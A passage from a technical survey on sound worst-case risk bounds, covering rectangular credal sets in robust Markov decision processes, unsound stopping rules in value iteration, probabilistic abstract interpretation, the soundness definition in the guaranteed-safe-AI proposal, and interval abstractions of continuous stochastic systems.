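A weaker version of independence, called s-rectangularity, keeps nature's choices at different states independent but allows its choices for different actions at the same state to be linked. The version defined in the background section is (s,a)-rectangularity. Ou and Bi explain that nature sees the action before it picks a distribution under (s,a)-rectangularity, but must pick first under s-rectangularity. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, the agent's guaranteed expected reward is 55 if nature sees the action and 75 if it doesn't. The distinction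 matters only for controllers that randomise, because nature learns nothing from seeing the action if the controller always takes the same one in a given state.

### Choosing once or at every step

A real system can be more constrained than the model because its states are linked, or because an unknown quantity stays constant over time. A vehicle's mass, for example, is unknown but fixed, while the wind changes from minute to minute. Suilen and colleagues, using Iyengar's terms, call the uncertainty static when nature must pick one distribution for each state and action and keep to it on every visit, which suits a fixed unknown, and dynamic when nature can choose again on each visit, which suits a varying one.

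A nature that chooses at every step can always repeat its first choice, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of a nature that chooses only once. The induction above covers choices that change at every step, so the recursion is sound in both cases. A bound that assumes one fixed choice is unsound if the unknown varies. In the sensor example, if θ drops from 0.8 to 0.2 between the two readings, the real risk is 0.64, which is higher than the 0.25 calculated for a fixed θ.

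Iyengar's lemma, as Suilen and colleagues state it, says that the optimal policies under static and dynamic uncertainty have the same worst-case value if the model is (s,a)-rectangular and both the agent and nature use stationary policies. A policy is stationary if its choices depend only on the current state (and, for nature, the action). The lemma covers maximising reward over an unlimited horizon, and they mention a similar result for reaching a set of states in interval Markov chains. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) extends the agreement to undiscounted total and long-run average rewards for a large class of (s,a)-rectangular models. In these models, giving nature memory does not make the worst case any worse.

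For safety, the most useful version is the theorem by Krak and colleagues on hitting probabilities, the probabilities of ever reaching a given set of states. They assume a non-empty, closed and convex set of transition matrices with "separately specified rows", which is another name for rectangularity. The lower and upper hitting probabilities are then the same whether the set of models contains only Markov chains with one fixed matrix or every process compatible with the local sets. A third definition, based on betting, also gives the same values. Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026) rely on this theorem in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* to restrict their analysis to fixed matrices.

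Intuitively, with unlimited time ahead, the situation at a state is the same on every visit, so whatever was worst the first time is worst again. This argument fails when there is a deadline, because the number of steps left changes between visits. Krak and colleagues warn that the two kinds of model generally give different bounds for quantities that depend on a state more than one step ahead.

The difference also appears in the probability of an accident within a fixed horizon. Suppose the horizon is three steps, and a healthy machine stays healthy with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise develops a fault. The fault may be fast or slow, in unknown proportion. A fast fault causes an accident at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise clears up for good. A slow fault always causes an accident two steps later.

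If nature can choose at every step, it makes the first fault slow, which causes an accident at step three with probability 0.5. If the machine is still healthy after one step, a slow fault would come too late, so nature switches to a fast one. This adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total accident probability of 0.625. If the proportion of slow faults is fixed, all slow faults give 0.5, all fast faults give 0.375, and mixtures lie in between, so the maximum is 0.5. With no time limit, both kinds of nature reach 1 by making every fault slow, as the theorem implies.

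So the agreement does not always hold for finite horizons. Suilen and colleagues write that the distinction matters only in cyclic models with an infinite horizon. That is right if the state includes the step count, because then no state occurs twice in a run. But "choosing once" then means choosing once for each state and time, which allows an unknown constant to change from one step to the next. If the unknown is fixed and there is a deadline, the recursion is likely to be somewhat pessimistic. It is exact in the S-W-U example because the same extreme probabilities are worst at every step.

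Even with an unlimited horizon, there may be no single worst model. In an example by Sangalli and colleagues, a system leaves its starting state for the target with probability 1/n and for a harmless dead end with probability 1/n², and otherwise stays put. It eventually hits the target with probability n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. But in the limit the system never moves, and the probability is 0. The upper probability is therefore 1, yet no matrix in the set attains it. If the target is an accident, every model tried in a search will give a risk below the upper probability.

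When the set is not rectangular, the worst case also depends on what nature sees before it chooses again. Grand-Clément shows for discounted rewards that if nature re-chooses after seeing the current state, it does exactly as much damage as one fixed choice from the s-rectangular extension. If it also sees the action, the same holds for the (s,a)-rectangular extension. So if the unknowns change over time, a rectangular model can be accurate even when the original set links the states. If nature has to choose before it sees the state, the links still restrict it, but it can still do more damage by changing its choice over time. In one of his examples, a system with two states earns a reward whenever it stays where it is. Nature can send everything to the first state, send everything to the second, or mix the two. By alternating, it keeps the reward at zero, which no fixed choice can do.

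The two assumptions also lead to different controllers. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the controller doesn't know which is which. If this is fixed, the controller can guess once, look at the result and choose correctly from then on. If nature can change it every time, past results don't help, and the best the controller can guarantee is reaching the good state half the time.

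### What happens without rectangularity

Rectangularity reduces precision, so it would be useful to compute the exact worst case for sets with links, but recent results suggest that no efficient general method exists. Grand-Clément's notes include a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that evaluating even one fixed controller over a convex set can be NP-hard. A fast algorithm for this problem would therefore also give fast algorithms for a very large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

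The proof frames nature's problem as route planning. The states are towns connected by one-way roads, and nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those on the roads into it. The second condition links the choices at different towns, so the set is not rectangular. The system earns a reward each time it visits its home town, so nature can lower the discounted reward by delaying the return. The average return time can't exceed the number of towns. Nature achieves the lowest possible discounted reward only if every return takes exactly that long, which requires a round trip that visits each town once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard. Ou and Bi give another hardness proof, based on the satisfiability of logical formulas.

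Choosing a special kind of link does not give a less pessimistic figure if the model is then solved by recursion. In *Dynamic Programming–Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) examined which sets allow a step-by-step recursion to give the exact worst case. If rewards may depend on the next state, only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets do. If they may not, some other sets also qualify, including one in which all transition probabilities are known mixtures of a few unknown distributions. But for every set that qualifies, there is a rectangular set that gives the same values.

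The rectangular case is much easier. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* covers discounted rewards and credal sets described by linear inequalities, which include intervals. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, linear programming evaluates a fixed controller in polynomial time. On present knowledge, deciding whether any controller meets a given threshold is harder. This problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, but a polynomial-time method for it would also solve parity games, whose complexity has been open for decades. For s-rectangular sets, the paper shows only that the decision is in PSPACE, which limits the memory needed but may allow exponential running time.

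### When the computed number is itself wrong

For a fixed horizon of n steps, the recursion takes exactly n passes through the states. For an unlimited horizon, programs usually repeat it until the values seem to settle, a method called value iteration. Starting from u₀, the values rise towards the upper probability from below. Each is a correct bound for its own number of steps, but all of them may be too low for the unlimited horizon. If the program stops early and reports the last value as an upper bound, the guarantee can be false even though the model and the mathematics are right.

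Suppose the S-W-U machine also has a safe exit: at each step from S, it goes out of service with probability 0.3, after which it can never fail. It still moves from S to W with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise stays in S. Let s and w be the upper probabilities of ever reaching U from S and from W. In the worst case, s = 0.2w + 0.5s and w = 0.3 + 0.7s, which gives s = 1/6, or about 0.167. A program that stops once no value changes by more than 0.01 stops after seven passes and reports 0.148, whereas an eighth pass would have given 0.154. If the tolerated probability of failure is 0.15, the program therefore certifies a machine that it should reject.

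The error can be far larger. If a system has an accident with probability one in a million at each step and otherwise stays in the same state, the first pass changes the value by 0.000001. A program with a stopping threshold of 0.00001 stops there and reports a risk of one in a million, although the true probability of an eventual accident is 1.

Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because each pass multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ, and a program can compute when to stop. But a discounted accident probability is not a bound on the chance of an accident, because with γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 is given a weight of only 0.37.

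In 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues reported that IntervalMDP.jl and PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, both used an unsound stopping criterion for models with intervals. Their own method gives a guaranteed precision at any time during the computation. The guarantee covers models in which the possible successors of each action are known and only their probabilities are uncertain, as well as some other models. Their prototype solved models with a million states in under a minute.

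Methods of this kind compute bounds from both sides, and the simplest is interval iteration. One sequence starts from 0 and rises, as before. The other starts from 1 at every state from which the system could reach U, and falls. The true value always lies between them, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. For the machine with a safe exit, seven passes give a range of 0.148 to 0.231. The upper end is already a sound bound, but 0.15 lies inside the range, so more passes are needed to tell whether the true value is above or below it.

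The falling sequence can get stuck at a bound that is sound but too high. A harmless state that only returns to itself satisfies the recursion with any value, so if it starts at 1, it stays at 1. The program has to find such states first and set them to 0. If the system can cycle forever among several states, those states need similar treatment.

Another remedy is to check the answer instead of trusting the program that produced it. Suppose v assigns a non-negative value to every state, with a value of 1 at unsafe states. If one pass of the recursion doesn't raise any of these values, then v is an upper bound for every horizon. This follows by the same induction as before, since u₀ is no greater than v, and if uₙ is no greater than v, then neither is uₙ₊₁. It agrees with Krak and colleagues' result that the exact upper hitting probability is the smallest non-negative solution of the recursion.

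For the machine with a safe exit, we can propose 0.17 for S, 0.42 for W and 0 for "out of service". One pass gives 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.169 for S and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.419 for W. Neither result exceeds its proposed value, so the risk from S is at most 0.17, however long the machine runs. The slightly lower proposal of 0.16 and 0.41 fails because the pass gives 0.162 for S, which is above 0.16. A short program can do this check in exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors. The proposed values can come from any method, even a solver with an unsound stopping rule, as long as someone rounds them up far enough to pass the check.

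## How abstract interpretation makes the same argument for programs

Computer scientists have used this kind of reasoning on ordinary programs since 1977, when Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a theory for proving facts about every possible run of a program. No algorithm can decide all such facts for all programs, so an analyser calculates with larger sets instead. These sets contain everything the program can do, and possibly more, so any error outside them cannot happen.

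### A program with one variable

Suppose a program reads a whole number x between 0 and 10, adds 5, doubles the result and then divides 100 by x − 40. The concrete state is the actual value of x at a given moment. Testing all eleven inputs would be easy here, but a program with several large variables has far too many to test. An interval analysis tracks only a lower and an upper bound on x. It starts with [0, 10], moves to [5, 15] after the addition and to [10, 30] after the doubling. Since 40 is outside the last interval, the program never divides by zero.

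The pair of numbers [10, 30] is an abstract element. A concretisation map, written γ, turns it into the set of states that it stands for, in this case the whole numbers from 10 to 30. Monniaux (2000), in *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics*, gives the soundness condition for a single step. Let f be the real step and f♯ its abstract counterpart. Then f♯ is sound if, for every abstract element a and every state x,

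x ∈ γ(a) implies f(x) ∈ γ(f♯(a)).

For doubling, f♯ maps [l, h] to [2l, 2h]. The condition holds because doubling a number between l and h gives a number between 2l and 2h.

If every step is sound, the whole program is sound by induction. If the initial state is in the initial set, the condition for the first step ensures that the second state is in the second set, the condition for the next step ensures that the third state is in the third set, and so on to the end. Each condition concerns one step only, so an engineer can check it without looking at the rest of the program. Where the program branches, the analyser follows both branches and takes an interval that covers both results.

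Loops need another technique because the number of passes may be unknown or unlimited. If successive passes give [1, 1], [1, 2], [1, 3] and [1, 4], the analyser can jump to [1, ∞), which is called widening. It then runs the abstract step once more. If the result lies inside the proposed interval, that interval covers every state the loop can reach, however many times it runs. The check at the end of the previous section works the same way, since values that one pass of the recursion does not raise are upper bounds for every horizon.

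Working with larger sets can cause false alarms. Suppose the program divides by x − 15 instead. The interval [10, 30] contains 15, so the analyser warns of a division by zero. But x is always even after the doubling, so the error can't happen. An analyser that also records whether x is odd or even would not raise this alarm.

### Replacing states by distributions

The argument for credal sets has the same structure, with an unknown distribution in place of an unknown state.

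| Program analysis | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|
| Actual state x | True distribution P* |
| Abstract element, such as an interval for x | Description of a credal set, such as an interval for each probability |
| x belongs to γ(a) | P* belongs to K |
| A larger set of states is still sound | A larger credal set is still sound |
| Abstract step that covers every real next state | Robust step that covers every real next-state distribution |
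| The forbidden state is outside the set | The upper probability is within the tolerance |
| False alarm | Upper probability above the tolerance, although the real risk is below it |

Precision is lost in the same way too. Suppose a system has three possible next states, with probabilities (t, t, 1 − 2t) for some unknown t between 0.1 and 0.4. From these states the probability of a later accident is 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. The overall risk is then

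t × 1 + t × 0 + (1 − 2t) × 0.5 = 0.5,

whatever the value of t. Now keep only an interval for each outcome: [0.1, 0.4] for the first, [0.1, 0.4] for the second and [0.2, 0.8] for the third. These intervals also allow the distribution (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), with a risk of 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), with a risk of 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. No distribution within the intervals goes further in either direction, so the calculated range is [0.35, 0.65]. It contains the true value, but with a tolerance of 0.6 the system would fail certification.

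The intervals do not record that the first two probabilities are equal. Interval analysis of programs omits the same kind of information after the assignment y := 10 − x. If x is between 0 and 10, so is y, and the analysis gives a range of 0 to 20 for x + y, although the sum is always 10. A richer description that keeps linear relations between the quantities fixes both problems. Adding the constraint that the first two probabilities are equal narrows the range back to exactly 0.5, but the calculation is harder than sorting successors by value.

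### Upper bounds for programs with random inputs

Classical analysis does not distinguish what is possible from what is likely. Monniaux's example is the program that controls a photocopier. The photocopier's sensors sometimes fail because of wear or scraps of paper, and if enough of them fail together, the machine goes wrong. A classical analyser can only report that this is possible, but the manufacturer wants an upper bound on its probability.

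Monniaux represents a program's result as a set of probability distributions, which covers both random inputs and inputs known only to lie in a range. The abstract element is a list of regions, each with a weight cap. It stands for every distribution that can be split into parts, one per region, where each part lies inside its region and weighs no more than that region's cap. To bound the probability of an event from above, the analyser adds the caps of all regions that overlap the event. This is sound because the parts in the other regions contribute nothing.

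Suppose a program adds two independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fails if the sum exceeds 1.8. The true probability of failure is 0.02. An analyser can cut each number's range into halves with weight 0.5. The four combinations place the sum in [0, 1], in [0.5, 1.5] twice, and in [1, 2], each with weight 0.25. Only the last region extends beyond 1.8, so the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.25. Ten pieces per number lower the bound to 0.03, and a hundred lower it to 0.021. But the number of combinations rises from 4 to 100 and then to 10,000, and each additional random number multiplies it by the number of pieces. The analyser can merge regions to save memory, which keeps the bound sound but loosens it.

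Now suppose the program also adds a sensor offset between 0 and 0.1 whose distribution is unknown. The analyser raises the upper end of every region by 0.1. With ten pieces per number, the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.06. In the worst case, the offset always equals 0.1 and the true risk is 0.045.

The method is much less precise for narrow windows. The probability that the sum of the two random numbers lies between 0.99 and 1.01 is about 0.02, but ten pieces per number give an upper bound of 0.28. The method tracks how much weight each region holds but not where in the region it lies, so all the weight in any region that overlaps the window could be inside it. Monniaux observed the same effect when analysing the sum of four random numbers between −1 and 1. With ten pieces per number, the bounds were poor for windows of length 0.2 and better for windows of length 1.

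These bounds depend on successive random numbers being independent. A real generator calculates each number from its internal state, so its numbers are not strictly independent. Monniaux regards the ideal generator as accurate enough for most analyses. That is reasonable for a photocopier, but not if an attacker can predict the generator's output.

### Working backwards, and sampling

In *Backwards Abstract Interpretation of Probabilistic Programs*, Monniaux (2001) starts from the event instead of the inputs. A weight function g(x) gives the probability that the event follows from input x. One of the paper's programs adds to x the average of two independent random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, then tests whether the result lies between −1 and 1. For this program, g(0) = 1, g(1) = 0.5, g(1.5) = 0.125 and g(2) = 0. If the input is random, the probability of the event is the average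 of g over the input distribution.

An exact g is usually too complicated to compute, so the analyser uses a step function that is never below it. The step function's average is at least as large as g's, so the answer is an upper bound. The function uₙ(x) in the previous section's recursion is a weight function of this kind, computed backwards from the unsafe states and rounded up wherever the transition probabilities are unknown. A backwards analysis also shows which inputs are most likely to lead to the failure, which a single overall bound does not.

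A third method combines abstract interpretation with random testing. In *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, Monniaux (2001) divides the inputs into those with a known distribution, such as sensor failures, and those without one, such as the keys that a user presses. Treating key presses as random would be a mistake, because if an unlikely combination of keys stops a copier from counting pages, some users will learn it and make free copies.

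The method draws the random inputs many times. For each draw, an abstract interpreter covers everything the user might do and checks whether it can rule out a failure. The fraction of draws for which it cannot estimates an upper bound on the probability of failure. This estimate may be too low by chance, so the analyst adds a margin t. With n draws, the probability that the result is still too low is at most e^(−2nt²). A margin of 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 23,000 draws, and a margin of 0.001 takes 2.3 million. The method therefore needs many draws when failures are rare, and its guarantee holds only with the chosen confidence.

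### Scenarios

Cousot and Monerau (2012), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, give a framework that covers many of these analyses. They treat all the random choices in a run as made before it starts. A scenario is one complete list of the outcomes of these choices, and once it is fixed, no randomness remains in the program. The meaning of a probabilistic program is then a function from scenarios to ordinary program behaviours, together with a probability distribution over the scenarios.

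One of their programs sets x to 1 or 2 with equal probability. It then sets y to 0 with probability x/3, and otherwise to 1. If y is 0, z becomes 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 4. If y is 1, z becomes 1 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 3. The three random choices give eight scenarios. Two of them end with z = 3, with probabilities 2/15 and 4/15, so the probability of z = 3 is 0.4.

Let z = 3 stand for an accident, and suppose nobody trusts the figure of 1/5. The analyst can merge the scenarios that differ only in that choice. The merged scenarios have a total probability of 1/2, and z is known only to be 1 or 3 in them, so the probability of an accident is now between 0 and 1/2. Merging all eight scenarios leaves a single one in which z may be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the bounds become 0 and 1. Classical abstract interpretation is this extreme case, in which all probabilistic information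 has been discarded and the analyser reports only that an accident is possible.

Merging scenarios is one of three ways to simplify in this framework. The analyst can also replace the exact behaviour in each scenario with an abstract element, such as an interval, and so reuse existing analysers. The third way is to record only how probable each abstract result is, and not which scenarios produce it. This gives statements such as "x is between 1 and 4 with probability at least 0.7". As with the marbles in the background section, these lower bounds are not additive, so the bound for [0, 10] can exceed the sum of the bounds for [0, 5] and [5, 10].

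When a program branches on a condition whose probability is uncertain, say between 0.5 and 0.7, Cousot and Monerau analyse the two branches separately and keep every mixture with a weight in that range. This is the same as a transition interval in an IMDP. For some loops, they follow a limited number of passes exactly and then allow anything to happen. If each further pass has probability 1/2, the chance of going beyond ten passes is below 0.001, so allowing anything after the tenth pass adds less than 0.001 to the bound.

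### Guaranteed expected values

Another approach is to calculate lower bounds directly from a program's text. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2020) uses a small programming language, pGCL, with two kinds of choice. A probabilistic choice takes the left branch with probability p and the right branch otherwise. A demonic choice can take either branch, with no specified probability, and the analysis assumes the worse one.

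The calculation starts with a score for each final state and works back to the beginning. Write wp(C, s) for the expected score that program C guarantees if s gives the scores of the final states. The main rules are:

- for a probabilistic choice between L and R, wp is p × wp(L, s) + (1 − p) × wp(R, s);
- for a demonic choice between L and R, wp is the smaller of wp(L, s) and wp(R, s);
- for C followed by D, wp is wp(C, wp(D, s)).

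If safe final states score 1 and all others score 0, the result is the lower probability that the program ends safely. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) notes that the underlying model, a function from states to sets of distributions, is essentially a Markov decision process. The rules therefore compute from program text what the previous section's recursion computes from a table of transitions.

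The guaranteed probability depends on whether a demonic choice comes before or after a random one. Suppose one coin shows heads with probability 0.7, a demonic choice sets a second coin, and the aim is for them to match. If the random toss comes first, the demon sees the result and always picks the opposite, so the guaranteed probability of a match is 0. If the demon chooses first, its best choice is tails, and the guaranteed probability is 0.3.

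The two kinds of choice together can express a coin whose probability of heads is known only to be between 1/3 and 2/3. This probability may change from one toss to the next, as in the recursion.

A program with demonic choices can serve as an early design. Replacing a demonic choice with something more specific, such as a fair coin, never lowers the guaranteed score, because the minimum is then taken over fewer possibilities. A proof about the early design therefore still holds for the finished program. The programmer can remove possibilities because they decide what the program does, whereas nobody can shrink a set of physical possibilities this way.

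Some versions take the maximum instead. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) uses both, and *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) resolves choices to maximise the expected score. The maximum is cautious only if the score counts accidents rather than safe outcomes.

Monniaux objects that such rules, though suited to computer-aided design and verification, are hard to automate. Loops are the main obstacle, because someone usually has to supply a suitable bound for the calculation to check. Abstract interpretation finds a bound automatically by widening, but it may be a poor one.

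### The definition of a sound abstraction

Abstract interpretation also appears in the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels of safety. The second-highest level consists of models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. A footnote defines a sound abstraction by three maps and a condition:

- f: X → ΔX gives, for each real state, a distribution over the next real state;
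- a: X → 𝒫A gives, for each real state, the set of abstract states that represent it;
- g: A → ΔA gives, for each abstract state, a distribution over the next abstract state;
- the maps satisfy f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g.

The compositions in this formula have to be read from left to right, so f ∘ a means "first f, then a". The usual mathematical order, "first a, then f", doesn't work here because a returns abstract states and f accepts only real ones. On the left side of the formula, the real system takes a step and the result is translated into abstract states. On the right side, the current state is translated first, and then the model takes a step. The condition is meant to ensure that the model allows for whatever the real system does.

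The two sides still have different types. On the left, f gives a distribution over real states and a turns each state into a set, so the result is a distribution over sets. On the right, a gives a set of abstract states and g turns each one into a distribution, so the result is a set of distributions. *Combining Weak Distributive Laws* (Goy and Petrişan, 2020) describes a map from the first type to the second. Given a distribution over sets, the map returns every distribution that can be made by choosing a distribution over the members of each set and mixing the chosen distributions with the original weights. For example, if the next state is "safe" with probability 0.7 and "safe or unsafe" with probability 0.3, the map gives every distribution in which "unsafe" has a probability between 0 and 0.3.

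With this conversion, and with ⪯ read as set inclusion, the condition requires the model to allow every distribution over abstract states that the real step can produce. This is the soundness condition for programs, with distributions in place of states. *Don't Try This at Home* (2018) cites a proof by Varacca and Winskel that no such conversion satisfies all the standard laws for combining chance and free choice, and Goy and Petrişan's version drops one of those laws. The order of chance and free choice therefore needs care, especially when several uncertain components run together.

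Read literally, the definition is also very strict. Suppose each real state has exactly one abstract state, as when a grid divides a continuous space into cells. Then each side contains a single distribution, and one side can include the other only if the two distributions are equal. All real states in a cell would therefore need the same probabilities of moving to every other cell. If one state in the cell leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, no choice of g satisfies the condition.

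The footnote gives "oplax coalgebra morphism" as another name for a sound abstraction, but the usual definition of that term does not help. Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, compares two distributions outcome by outcome and calls the first smaller if it gives no outcome a higher probability than the second does. Two distributions that each sum to 1 can satisfy this only if they are equal, so Desharnais works with distributions that may sum to less than 1.

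The natural fix is to let g return a set of distributions, as world models can in the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues. For the cell above, g would return every distribution with a crash probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The condition then requires only that the set contain the true distribution, which is the membership assumption from the earlier sections. Overlapping abstract states could also loosen the condition, because g would then supply several distributions for one real state, but an interval is simpler.

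### Where the comparison breaks down

When a classical analyser reports that x could be 15, an engineer can look for a run in which this happens. Finding one confirms the error, and proving that none exists shows that the alarm was false. When a probability bound is too high, there may be no such run to examine. In the (t, t, 1 − 2t) example, all three outcomes do occur, and only the worst-case weights are wrong. Testing is also less informative. McIver and Morgan point out that even correct probabilistic programs are almost certain to produce odd runs, so detecting an error requires a statistical analysis of many runs.

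The engineer can at least examine the distribution that produces the bound. In the example it is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and anyone who knows that the first two probabilities are equal will see that it is impossible. Over a long horizon, though, the looseness may come from many small overestimates, none of which looks wrong. If the real risk is 0.0001 per step and the model allows up to 0.001, the risk over 1,000 steps is about 0.095, while the bound is about 0.63, which is sound but of little use.

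The name "probabilistic abstract interpretation" can also mislead, because Alessandra Di Pierro and Herbert Wiklicky use it for a method that doesn't produce bounds. They represent a program's step as a matrix F, and the sorting of states into cells as a matrix A. Since A merges states, it has no inverse. They use a substitute called the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written A†, and define the abstract step as

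F♯ = A† F A,

where distributions are row vectors. Reading from left to right, A† spreads the probability of each cell over its states, F takes the real step, and A sorts the results back into cells. *Probabilistic data flow analysis* (2013) explains that this gives the closest approximation in the least-squares sense, the sense in which a regression line is closest to its data points.

When states are simply sorted into cells, A† gives equal weight to all states in a cell. Suppose a cell has ten states. Nine never lead to an accident at the next step, and the tenth does with probability 0.5. The method gives a risk of 0.05, which is right for a system equally likely to be in any of the ten states, but a system always in the tenth state has ten times that risk. An interval model would give a risk between 0 and 0.5, which is less precise but correct in both cases.

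Researchers who use the method acknowledge this. *Program Synthesis and Linear Operator Semantics* (2014) calls its analyses "possibly unsafe but maximally precise", and *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) contrasts its average-case results with the worst-case results of the classical theory. Cousot and Monerau also note that this line of work relaxes the usual notion of soundness because it concerns expected behaviour. A compiler needs an average to decide which branch of a program to make faster, but as a safety figure, an average has the same weakness as the earlier average over three models.

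## Replacing a continuous system by a finite model with probability intervals

The recursion needs a finite list of states, but a car's position or a room's temperature can take any value in a range. Engineers therefore divide the range into cells and treat each cell as one state. The probability of moving to another cell varies from point to point within a cell, so the finite model gives each transition an interval that contains the probability at every point in the starting cell.

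### The construction

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, illustrate the method with a point on a line. At each step it moves by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is the interval [−1, 1], the horizon is ten steps, and the point starts somewhere in [−0.25, 0.25]. Building the finite model takes four steps:

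1. Divide the safe set into cells. A width of 0.1 gives 20 of them.
2. Add one unsafe state, which the model never leaves, for everything outside the safe set.
3. For each pair of cells, find the smallest and largest probability, over all starting points in the first, of landing in the second. Do the same for landing in the unsafe state.
4. Solve the resulting interval model with the backward recursion.

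In the cell from 0.9 to 1, a point at 0.9 leaves the safe set at the next step with probability 0.159, and a point at 1 does so with probability 0.5, so the interval for this transition is [0.159, 0.5]. The probability of staying in the cell is 0.341 from either edge but 0.383 from the middle, so its interval is [0.341, 0.383]. Checking only the edges would make the upper bound too low.

If the system has actions, step 3 covers each action separately. The resulting controller looks up the current cell and takes the same action everywhere in it.

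Step 3 can be hard for nonlinear systems because it requires a search over infinitely many starting points. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search by also dividing the noise into pieces. For each piece, it computes a region that contains every next state the system can reach from the cell with noise from that piece. The lower bound for a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose region lies entirely inside the target. The upper bound is the total for the pieces whose region overlaps the target, which is also how Monniaux bounds a program's probability of failure. A region larger than necessary can widen the interval, but the bounds remain valid.

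A simpler method represents each cell by one point. For example, the probability of leaving the safe set from the midpoint of the cell [0.9, 1] is 0.309. Using midpoint probabilities for every cell gives an ordinary Markov chain, but getting a bound from it requires a separate allowance for the error. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that this allowance generally grows linearly with time and is often more conservative than intervals.

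### Why the bound covers every starting point

Let uₙ(i) be the recursion's upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe state from cell i within n steps. By the theorem, the real system, starting from any point in cell i, stays safe for n steps with probability at least 1 − uₙ(i).

The induction in the section on trajectories shows that the recursion's bound holds if the true distribution over the next state always belongs to the current state's credal set, so we only need to check this condition for the cells. Suppose the system is at a point x in cell i, and let T(j | x) be the true probability of landing in cell j, where j may also be the unsafe state. These probabilities add up to 1, and step 3 ensures that they lie within the intervals for cell i, so they form a distribution in cell i's credal set.

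The sequence of cells that the real system visits is usually not a Markov chain. A point that has just entered the cell [0.9, 1] from below is probably nearer to 0.9 than one that has come back from the edge, so its chance of leaving the safe set depends on its past. This doesn't affect the bound, because the condition holds at every point in the cell.

In this example, the intervals account only for the system's exact position within a grid cell, which the finite model leaves out. Laurenti and Lahijanian assume that the dynamics and the noise distribution are known exactly. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of the assumed value, the true probabilities may lie outside the intervals, however fine the grid is.

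### One system on two grids

With cells of width 0.1, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtain a guaranteed safety probability of 0.756 (a table in the same paper gives 0.751). With cells of width 0.02, they obtain 0.975, and the true value is 0.9884. The corresponding upper bounds on risk are 0.244 and 0.025, while the true risk is 0.0116, so the coarse grid overstates the risk by a factor of 21 and the fine grid by a factor of about two. The system, noise and horizon are the same in both calculations, so only the looseness of the model differs. With a risk tolerance of 0.05, the point would fail certification on the coarse grid and pass on the fine one.

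The model records which cell the point is in, but not where in the cell. If the point lands at 0.31, nature can choose the next transition as if it were at 0.4. So at every step, nature can in effect push the point towards the edge by up to one cell width, and by about half a width on average. Over ten steps, this adds up to about 0.5 on the coarse grid and 0.1 on the fine one. The edge is 0.75 away from the worst starting point. A real point that drifted by 0.5 would stay safe with probability about 0.76, and one that drifted by 0.1 with probability about 0.98, so this effect explains nearly all of the looseness. The error also grows with the horizon because each additional step allows another push.

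Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the grids with barrier functions, which need no grid in this example. A barrier function is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe point. If its value is at most b on the initial set, and its expected value rises by at most c in any step from a safe point, then the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (b + cN). When c is 0, this is the same kind of check as the one for proposed values at the end of the section on trajectories. The best polynomial barrier function guarantees 0.8386, which is better than the coarse grid but worse than the fine one. Raising the polynomial's degree from 12 to 16 did not improve it, whereas the grid's bound converges to the true value as the cells shrink. The barrier method is less precise partly because it adds the worst expected single-step increase, c, at every step, wherever the system is.

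### The number of cells

Laurenti and Lahijanian's convergence proof shows how the horizon and the dimension affect the cost. Let δ be the cell width, and let L limit how fast the one-step probabilities change as the starting point moves. Each step adds at most Lδ to the error, so after N steps the error is at most NLδ. To keep it below ε in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length l, one needs about

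(lNL/ε)ᵈ

cells. For the point on the line, L is about 4, and an error of 0.01 over ten steps requires 8,000 cells. With the same constants, two dimensions require 64 million and three require 512 billion. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of cells in one dimension and multiplies it by eight in three.

These figures are far too pessimistic. For cells of width 0.02, the formula bounds the error at 0.8, but the actual error is about 0.013. Laurenti and Lahijanian therefore recommend also computing an upper bound on the safety probability, by choosing the probabilities within the intervals that minimise the risk, and using the gap between the two bounds to judge the grid.

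The number of states still grows exponentially with dimension. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) analyse a heating system with 12 temperature ranges per room. The model has 145 states for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four, where each count includes one unsafe state. Ten rooms would need about 62 billion states. The number of intervals can grow with the square of the number of states.

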